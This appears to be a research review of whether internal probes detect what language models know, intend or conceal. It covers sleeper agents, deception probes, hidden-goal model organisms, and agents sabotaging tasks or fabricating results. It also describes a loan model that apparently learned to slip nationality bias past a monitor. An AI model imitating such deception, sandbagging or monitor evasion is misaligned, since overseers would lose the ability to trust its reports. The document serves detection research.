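A wide gap between what a probe can recover and what a model says can have a mundane cause, such as the model giving the same answer every time. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, to answer YES if a conclusion followed from a list of premises and NO if it did not. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others each differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

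A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers always tested the probe on a form of argument left out of its training data. Taken alone, this result seems to show that the model holds knowledge it does not state.

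But the model chooses between the two words by their scores:

margin = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers YES if the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 cases, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, so the model always answered YES. But the margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold of about 2.93. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both, but subtracting the new threshold would give 0.47 and −0.43, making both answers correct.

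| Qwen3-0.6B | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| The margin, with one fitted threshold | 0.887 | 81.0% |
| The probe | 0.964 | 89.8% |

Moving the threshold closes 31.0 of the 39.8 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's. It requires no access to the activations and hardly any information about the right answers. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which uses only the fact that half of the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0% accuracy. Showing the model four worked examples had a similar effect. The average margin moved almost exactly to the threshold, the ranking of the cases stayed similar, and accuracy rose to 81.4%.

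The remaining fifth is a better candidate for knowledge that the model holds but does not express in its answer, and it shrinks in larger models. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the margin had an AUC of 0.979 and the probe 0.989. However, the probe still recovered the right verdict in 63.4% of the 82 cases that this version got wrong.

It is less clear that the probe detects the model's judgment of whether the conclusion follows from the premises. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so it evidently relied heavily on how plausible the conclusion was as a sentence. Where swapping two nouns produced an equally plausible conclusion, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. Those cases are the best evidence that the model had inferred something from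 the premises.

The version of Qwen3-0.6B from before it was trained to please users already had a margin well above the threshold and said YES to nearly everything, so that training did not create the mismatch between the model's internal verdict and its answer. A misplaced threshold does not explain every failure of this kind. Villuri and colleagues also asked the model whether an ant following a series of moves on a grid would end at a given point. It again always said YES, but for paths of four to six moves the margin (0.538) and the probe (0.581) were both close to chance, so there was almost no unstated knowledge to recover.

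The hypothetical account of harmful fine-tuning used the same arithmetic. Villuri and colleagues measured the margin directly, so they could distinguish a missing signal from one that fell on the wrong side of a cutoff. Studies that compare a harm probe with a model's replies could do the same by recording the scores of a refusal's opening words as well as whether the model refused.

### When asking works better than probing

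If a model can describe its own behavior, a probe may not be needed. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One method had the model imitate recipes with these ingredients replaced, and another rewarded it for leaving them out. Both methods raised the share of dishes for which the model listed none of the five from 4% to about 90%.

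The training made the model worse at describing the rule. When asked to name ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five. The average fell to 0.16 after imitation training and 0.07 after training with rewards. The trained models also became much less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. Agarwal concludes that they had learned to suppress certain words regardless of who was cooking, which would also make it hard for them to name what they avoid. Adding 20 examples of the model listing its banned ingredients did not help.

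Agarwal then compared ways of predicting whether each ingredient would be missing from a recipe, for 100 dishes outside the training set.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best probe, from the activations before the recipe | 83.8% |
| The model's answer when asked which ingredients it would use | 87.8% |

The probe would have looked misleadingly impressive against a baseline that guesses the most common outcome for all the ingredients together, which is right only 65.0% of the time. Most of its modest advantage over the better baseline came from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal points out that a probe could gain this advantage by recognizing the cuisine. For example, a Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce whether or not anyone banned it.

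Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes used for the comparison. A model that left all five ingredients out of about 90% of its recipes could not produce that figure. This is another reason to treat the comparison as a test of predicting what a model's recipes will contain, banned ingredients or not, rather than as a test of a trained rule.

Asking the model worked better on that question. But asking a model which ingredients it would use is close to asking for the recipe itself, so it may answer by briefly doing the same task, without drawing on any knowledge about itself. This hardly matters for prediction, because the answer is still useful if it matches what the model does. It would matter a great deal if the model had reason to answer one way and act another, which is the situation that people who train deception probes worry about.

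The model could state what it would use, but it could seldom list what it would avoid. Someone who asked only for the list would conclude that the model had no access to its own tendencies, while the other way of asking suggested that it did.

### Which representations a model can put into words

That difference raises the question of why a model can report some of what it represents but not the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They use the theory as a guide to how the model functions and take no position on whether it has experiences.

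Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a corrected version of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that a direction in a middle layer means the same as it does in the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how small changes at each layer affect the final activation, at the same token and later ones, and averaged this effect over a thousand passages. The result is a matrix J for each layer:

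token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. Only a few dozen of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a small number of these directions can form.

They then tested whether being in the J-space makes a concept reportable. They used a separate method to compute a direction for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. When the model had silently chosen an item from a category and was about to name it, swapping the inside part for that of another item put the other item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part, scaled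 to the same size, did so in 5%. That effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

Some link with speech is built in, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The more informative result is that the other 93% or so could do very little. A probe trained on whole activations can also use that 93%, so it may recover a concept from a form that the model cannot put into words.

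The same information can also govern one behavior and not another. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so the researchers could not have told from the lens which tasks depended on that direction.

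In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in the right place, which requires some record of line length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines. Using a fact therefore requires some representation of it, but not necessarily in the form the model uses to talk. The question brought the fact into that form, as asking a model for an estimate may have done in the strategic games.

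The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it produces a list of active words without showing how they relate. A concept missing from the list might still be reportable. Gurnee and colleagues found that tasks tend to depend on the J-space when the model must use an intermediate result in a new operation, but they have no rule for predicting which tasks will. Anthropic's summary of the work lists fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts among the things that do not need the J-space. A refusal that training had made routine could plausibly not need it either, in which case the model might be unable to say what triggered the refusal.

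### Not saying and not acting

Stating a fact is one kind of action for a chat model, so it isn't surprising that the two gaps share causes. The relevant information may be missing when it is needed. A secret-keeping model can refuse without retrieving its secret, and an office agent can confirm a booking when the email with the warning is no longer in its input. The information may also be present but fall on the wrong side of a threshold, as in the model that always said YES, or be in a form that affects only some outputs, as with the Spanish passage.

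One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows both gaps. They found pairs of options between which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" was prominent in the lens right after this forced choice, yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. When they forced it to state a factual error or misstate another person's preference, "BUT" was much weaker, even though the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case.

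When a probe's reading conflicts with a model's answer on a question of knowledge, a researcher can check which is right, because the secret word is "gold" and a conclusion either follows or doesn't. A disposition offers no such independent fact to check against. If a probe predicts that a model will refuse and the model complies, the probe was wrong about that case, and the only further evidence is what the model does in other cases.

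Moving the cutoff for YES made more answers correct, which is good reason to call the original cutoff a mistake and to say that the model had the information all along. A refusal cutoff can't be judged this way, because no fact about the world determines which setting shows the model's real disposition. Moving it changes how often the model refuses, so the cutoff is part of the disposition. For example, a model that represents harm accurately but refuses only when the signal is extremely strong is disposed to comply.

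Pushing a model to answer provides stronger evidence about its knowledge than about its dispositions. If prefilling gets a model to complete "My secret is" with the right word, that one success is nearly enough to show that the model already knew the word, since it could hardly have guessed it. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison shows only what the model does under that jailbreak. It does not show that the model was already willing to give the explanation in ordinary conversations, and the model's refusals without the jailbreak still count as evidence. A description of the disposition has to cover how the model behaves with and without the jailbreak, and in many other conditions.

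Harm probes can be used to detect whether a request is harmful and to predict whether the model will answer it, which is one reason people misread them. Labels can settle whether a request is harmful, at least in clear cases, and a probe can score well on that question. Whether the model will answer is a separate prediction, and Agarwal's recipes suggest two baselines that a probe should have to beat there: a guess based on how often the model usually refuses, and the model's own answer when asked what it would do.

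## Probes trained to detect deception

Labeling a reply as deceptive is much harder than labeling a request as harmful. A high score on a deception probe could mean that the text is about deception, that the model has made a false statement, that somebody told the model to deceive, or that the model intends to mislead. Only an intention to mislead would reveal much about the model's aims. The four possibilities usually occur together in training data, so a probe can be accurate without its makers knowing which one it detects.

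### Probes on backdoored models

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved badly only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. MacDiarmid and colleagues soon reported that simple probes could detect them.

A probe can predict a model's bad behavior after a trigger even if the model has no plan. The trigger changes the model's output, so it must also change its activations. A probe that detects this change will predict the behavior well, whether the model is waiting for a chance to do harm or has only learned to respond to a phrase. Smith and colleagues ask which description fits, and read MacDiarmid's follow-up work as suggesting a conditioned reflex. The answer matters a great deal for whether the probe would work on a model that decides to deceive in a situation nobody trained it for.

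### Why confident labels are scarce

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They adapt a scale from research on animals to distinguish it from simpler kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closest to the opossum, since nothing in its training required it to consider what Alice would think.

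To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need replies that are clearly strategic deception and replies that clearly aren't. Whether a reply counts depends on the model's beliefs and aims, which can't be determined from its actions alone. Honest examples are hard to confirm too, because a successful deceiver would also look honest.

One of their cases is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to process loan applications. It summarizes each application, and another copy of the model uses the summary to make the decision. The researchers biased the data so that the model earned more reward for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored backgrounds more critically, which influenced the decision without alerting the monitor.

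It is unclear whether a deception detector should flag these summaries. The model may be planning to get information past the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities that doesn't involve representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, because the training was so narrow, but think confirming this would take further investigation. Researchers could test this by telling the model that no monitor is present, or that the reader already knows each applicant's nationality, and checking whether the critical language disappears. Without such tests, they cannot safely use the summaries as examples of strategic deception.

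Another case is the secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president, which comes from MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty. MASK would label the agent's denial dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubted that the model treated the scene as real. They showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK and prompts written by real developers, and asked whether each was likely to occur in deployment. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the job of the person behind a MASK prompt, it often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher.

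These answers are consistent with the denial being only role-play. But the questions may have raised the doubt, so the answers don't prove that the model had any while playing the agent.

MASK's labels can also miss deception. In one scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks the church's AI assistant whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The assistant admits that they are, then invents reassuring details, including that the problem is confined to areas away from the sanctuary. The labeling procedure checks only the claim about the staff's awareness, so it labels the reply honest.

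Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find them useful but insufficient. Researchers could look only for knowingly false statements, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but they would then label as honest any deception the model doesn't put into words. They could train a belief into a model and teach it to lie about that belief, but fine-tuning may change only what the model says, so they would still have to check that it holds the belief. Agents that misreport their work provide more natural examples, though each example has more possible explanations. Detectors trained on simple lies might generalize to strategic deception, but nobody could confirm this without examples of strategic deception.

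### What a pair of instructions teaches a probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' widely used 2025 deception probe is trained on examples labeled honest or deceptive according to the prompt. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then supply the same unfinished reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the", so that the text does not reveal whether the statement is true or false. The probe learns to distinguish the two prompts.

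They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a cutoff that flagged 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the figure fell to 73.2% after the researchers corrected a discrepancy in the code that sets the cutoff.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of prompts explained 71.0%.

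They then tested the probes on ten deception datasets. With the original prompts, the probes had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative raised this by 0.032. Using a different pair of prompts for each dataset, from a set designed mostly around particular types of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because they chose each dataset's best probe by its score on that same dataset. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that probes matched to the type of deception could perform this well when that type is known in advance.

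Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the pairs capture deceptive intent instead of content. Both sides of a pair contain the same reply, the probe's input excludes the end of the statement, and the topic of the facts made little difference. This is good evidence that the probe has not just learned to recognize false statements. But the two sides also differ in their instructions, and attention can carry information about the instruction to every later token. A probe that detected only an instruction to deceive would pass the same checks, and its performance could depend just as much on the wording of the prompts. The model also had no choice about what to say, so it is odd to speak of its intention.

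Two of the datasets fit the simpler explanation. In one, the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, and the original probe had an AUC of 0.984. In the other, a part of MASK that uses pressure to induce lies, its AUC was 0.374, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. A probe that had found a general intention to deceive should not have ranked the replies backward, but two datasets are not enough to settle the question.

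### Lies that come from training

A model that has learned to lie in training can do so without an instruction in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues studied this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. These included models that secretly assume the user is a woman and others that deliberately do badly on math questions asked in English. All deny the behavior when asked.

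To check the models' beliefs, the researchers kept only replies whose chain of thought showed the belief. They also gave some of the models new tasks that depended on the belief. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use the feminine form "allée" when it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of these tasks with one base model and 78% with another.

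The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt to 0.52 on the trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance. A new probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

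Training wasn't the only cause of these failures. The instruction-pair probe still performed near chance when the researchers put the gender secret in a system prompt instead of training it into the model. The new probe did well on that version, so training probably caused the new probe's decline.

Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in this work. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that another method can already identify.

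### Training probes on contradictions

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results with new training data and larger probes. They aim to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. They trained mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, because labeling those doesn't require investigating the model.

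Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts. About three quarters add a follow-up question to an existing example, and label the model's answer to it.

| Original reply | Answer to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

A probe can't classify all four cases correctly just by detecting a lie in the conversation or the answer "Yes". It has to combine the answer with the earlier conversation, so these examples do more than the instruction pairs to rule out a probe that detects only the topic of deception. But they don't train the probe to detect intentions, because almost all the transcripts came from other sources and the model whose activations it read had not generated the answers.

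The simplest of the four kinds of probe averages linear probes from six layers. The axial probe, which makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents a concept, is a small network with between 6.8 and 8.4 million parameters, depending on the model, that combines information across layers and tokens. To use a probe, the researchers ask the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", write in each possible answer, and subtract:

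contrast score = probe output after "Yes" − probe output after "No"

If the model has lied, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so the score should be high. Anything that raises both outputs equally, such as a conversation about fraud, cancels out.

#### Detecting sabotage by agents

The researchers tested the probes on agents that use tools to do ordinary work. In some runs, the system prompt also gave the agent a hidden harmful task. After each step, they asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the contrast score, treating "No" as the lie.

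The best probes separated steps that served the hidden task from other steps with an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of tasks. The strongest text monitors, language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a cutoff that flagged 1% of the other steps. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one probe's detection rate for steps from the start of sabotage onward was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a text monitor's. Probes also took far less compute to run, and their AUC on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

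The probes had one advantage over the text monitors, which did not see the system prompt, because the agent's activations could carry information from it, including the instruction to sabotage. But a probe that detected only this instruction would also have flagged steps before the sabotage began, and those flags would have counted as errors. The results are therefore better evidence that the probes detected the sabotage than that they detected the instruction. They don't establish that the probes would catch an agent that sabotaged without being told to.

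### When the transcript cannot settle the label

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that depend on what the model itself believes. In one test, they chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that sometimes changed its answer. They asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. From Qwen3.5-9B upward, the axial probe detected the changed answers almost perfectly, but so did a score that needs no probe:

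self-report score = log p(admitting the lie) − log p(denying it)

A model can deny every lie and still give a confession a higher probability when it has lied than when it hasn't. Similarly, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions in the model that always said YES.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. The probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But another language model labeled the answers by judging whether they were true, which doesn't establish what the tested model believed. The probes might also have detected the typical wording of an official position rather than deception.

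#### Models with hidden goals

The most demanding test used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, sometimes naming its actual goal and sometimes one it did not have, so a denial could be a lie or the truth. They excluded the chain of thought from the probes' input.

| Hidden behavior | AUC of axial probe | AUC of self-report | Lies the probe caught |
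|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praising work by Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Underperforming on math in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
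| Promoting Bird Labs to some customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

The probe's median AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the two probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on their organisms, although the conditions were not identical. The self-report score also had a median AUC of 0.91, so for these models the probe had no clear advantage over the probabilities of the model's own answers. At the cutoff used in the last column, which flagged at most 2% of each model's honest denials, the probe caught a median of only 40% of lies.

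For the seven older models, the lies and the honest denials concern different subjects. Fine-tuning may have changed how a model represents the subject of its hidden behavior, and a probe could respond to that change without detecting a lie. The Bird Labs model controls for this. It recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, but not a free customer. On questions about computer chips, it recommended the company 158 out of 159 times to enterprise customers and never to free customers. It denies having this goal to both groups, so the same denial is a lie when told to enterprise customers and apparently true when told to free customers.

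At the same cutoff, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. This is the strongest result in the study, because the goal is the same in both cases and neither prompt tells the model to lie. The customer label could act like a sleeper agent's trigger, but the probe was trained on general falsehoods, not on examples of this model's denials. Its success suggests that a false denial has something in common with the contradictions in the probe's training data. The topic still had some effect, since denials to free customers scored higher than honest answers about other goals, with an AUC of 0.745.

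The researchers suggest that the probe failed on the math model because that model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. In its chain of thought, the model tends to mention being "trained to" underperform instead of stating that it does underperform. When they included an example of the behavior in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example also made the model's denial contradict the transcript, which is the kind of falsehood the probe was trained on. If researchers took every missed lie as evidence that the model lacked the belief, no result could count against the probe.

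### Signals before an agent misreports its work

These tests apply the probe to a statement or action that has already occurred. Predicting behavior requires an earlier signal. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist, and did not tell it to deceive. In some runs it reported the problem, and in others it fabricated a file or a result. The researchers identified the first step that revealed whether the model would report the problem or fabricate something, and used only the activations from earlier steps.

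The detector averages these activations and uses a learned measure of similarity to compare them with the averages from honest and deceptive training runs. It predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.894. A detector trained without the last seven steps before the decision reached 0.904, but this small increase does not mean that earlier activations are more informative, because shorter runs had no steps left to include. In a separate comparison, the average AUC rose from 0.512 after the first step to 0.800 after ten, so the signal seems to develop during the task.

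They also steered runs that the detector flagged, pushing the activations toward the honest average. Of the 216 runs that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 became honest, while 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. These results use the steering strength that produced the most honest outcomes, so the benefit may be smaller on new tasks. Still, steering along this direction clearly affected what the agent did.

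Li and colleagues describe the signals as predictors of behavior, not direct evidence of intent, because the labels come from what the agent did. An agent might go on to fabricate a result because it has not noticed that a file is missing, or because it has started to guess, well before it has anything to conceal. The text of its earlier steps might predict the same behavior, so it would help to compare the detector with a monitor that reads only that text. The prediction is useful to someone who wants to know what the agent will do next, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

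### How much of the labeling problem remains

The evidence for what the Bird Labs model believes is much stronger than the evidence in MASK. Its training, recommendations and chain of thought all indicate the same hidden goal. This largely solves the problem of labeling which statements a model built this way knows to be false. The evidence does not show that the model lies strategically, because it was also trained to deny the goal and could be doing so out of habit.

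Labels taken from the chain of thought are also a problem for the hidden-goal tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the model's reasoning. The probes had no access to that reasoning, but the tests still cover only goals that the model puts into words, so the probes' performance on goals that never appear in its reasoning is unknown.

Nor does a low score provide much reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and that a probe would flag 40% of false denials and 2% of true ones. After one denial:

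If the probe flags it: 0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 69%

If it does not: 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 6%

A flag would justify an investigation, but the absence of one would change little. Even this calculation assumes that the error rates carry over to a new model, whereas the researchers set each cutoff using answers they already knew to be honest. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible to use lie detectors as one auditing tool among several, but they think using them to establish with high confidence that a model lacks a goal is far beyond current methods. The newer probes' low detection rates give little reason to revise that judgment about high-confidence use.

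A low score also applies only to the conditions tested. An auditor who questioned the Bird Labs model while posing as a free customer would find little sign of a lie and could wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal with any customer.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a harmful model that believes its own justifications. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behavior, one that conceals its hostility and one that rationalizes it. In one range of layers, the probes flagged the concealing model in 96% of cases but the rationalizing model in only 21%. They flagged an ordinary model more often than the rationalizing one, in 33% of cases, so a flag was poor evidence of hostility.

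## Training experiments in which internal directions predict behavior

Further training can change a model's behavior far beyond the examples it trained on, and several experiments have found directions in the activations that track such changes. These experiments are the best evidence that a disposition can be read from activations. They mostly start from a behavior and look for the direction behind it, whereas a harm probe starts from a property of the request.

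### Traits extracted from a model's own replies

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the method and adapt it to models that have had no chat training. The researchers prompt the model to show the trait and, separately, to show its opposite. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only replies that pass on both. They average the model's activations over the words of each remaining reply, then take the mean for each of the two sets. The persona vector, v, is the difference between these means.

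The harmfulness direction is also a difference in means, but it comes from requests, whereas v comes from text the model wrote that visibly expresses the trait. If the model ignores an instruction to be evil, its reply is excluded. But the instruction is still in the model's input while it writes, so v could partly represent having received it, as with deception probes. Steering on neutral questions helps rule this out, because those prompts contain no such instruction.

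Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They extracted the vectors using one set of 20 questions and steered on a different set of 20. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from very early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. Traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

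A model without chat training does not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do. The resulting vector also made the chat model's replies more evil, so a direction derived from a fictional character's malice can influence how the assistant behaves. But the existence of this direction shows only that the model can write like an evil character, as can many models that nobody would call evil. The relevant evidence about the model's disposition is how far its activations lie along the direction when nobody is steering it or asking for evil.

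A natural way to measure how far training has moved a model is to run the same prompts before and after:

shift = (mean h after training − mean h before training) · v / ‖v‖

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. Steering along the vectors could also cause or suppress those changes.

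### The "toxic persona" feature

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

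The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, and compared the values from before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with 1,000 of the features whose activation had increased most, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

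The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

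Their explanation is that the model learned many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it. Such a character also does other bad things, so the model becomes misaligned on subjects that weren't in its fine-tuning data. Some support comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning after training that rewarded incorrect answers.

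The increase in this one feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, and a single prompt was enough to measure it. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had not chosen the feature for increasing in nine of the misaligned models and for causing misalignment when they steered with it. But finding the feature did not depend entirely on their choice of test questions, since it was still among the top 100 features when they measured the increases on the fine-tuning data instead.

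The feature predicts whether a model will be misaligned better than it predicts how. Steering toward it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering toward a satire feature did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mix of misbehavior that steering toward any single feature produced. Features that become less active may also matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) treats the 200 features whose activity decreased most in each area as candidates for steering a model back toward aligned behavior, and prioritizes those associated with refusal, safety guidance and empathy.

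### Signals that preceded the behavior

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

They present this increase as a possible early warning, which it would be for a developer deciding whether to add more of the same data. But the models that became misaligned were separate ones, trained on a larger share of bad examples. In a model trained on 5% bad examples, the increase could reflect misbehavior too rare for the test to catch, or it could be a false alarm. Distinguishing the two would require many more samples from that model, or a search for prompts that bring out the misbehavior.

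Another of their experiments is better evidence that the feature can reveal a problem that a behavioral test misses. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Brief retraining can also make these predictions outdated. Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore nearly remove a general disposition to give malicious answers while leaving more of the accompanying habit of writing insecure code.

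### Forecasts made before training

Measuring a shift along a persona vector or feature requires a model that has already been fine-tuned. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast the result of fine-tuning from the data alone. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), runs the model on the training examples before fine-tuning and averages its activations at the last token of each. It then steers the model with this average while the model answers test questions, which is meant to imitate the effect of training on the data. The researchers tested MDF on data that makes a model favor something the data never mentions, such as pandas. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data detected any bias. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B for its favorite animal, leader or place.

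| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

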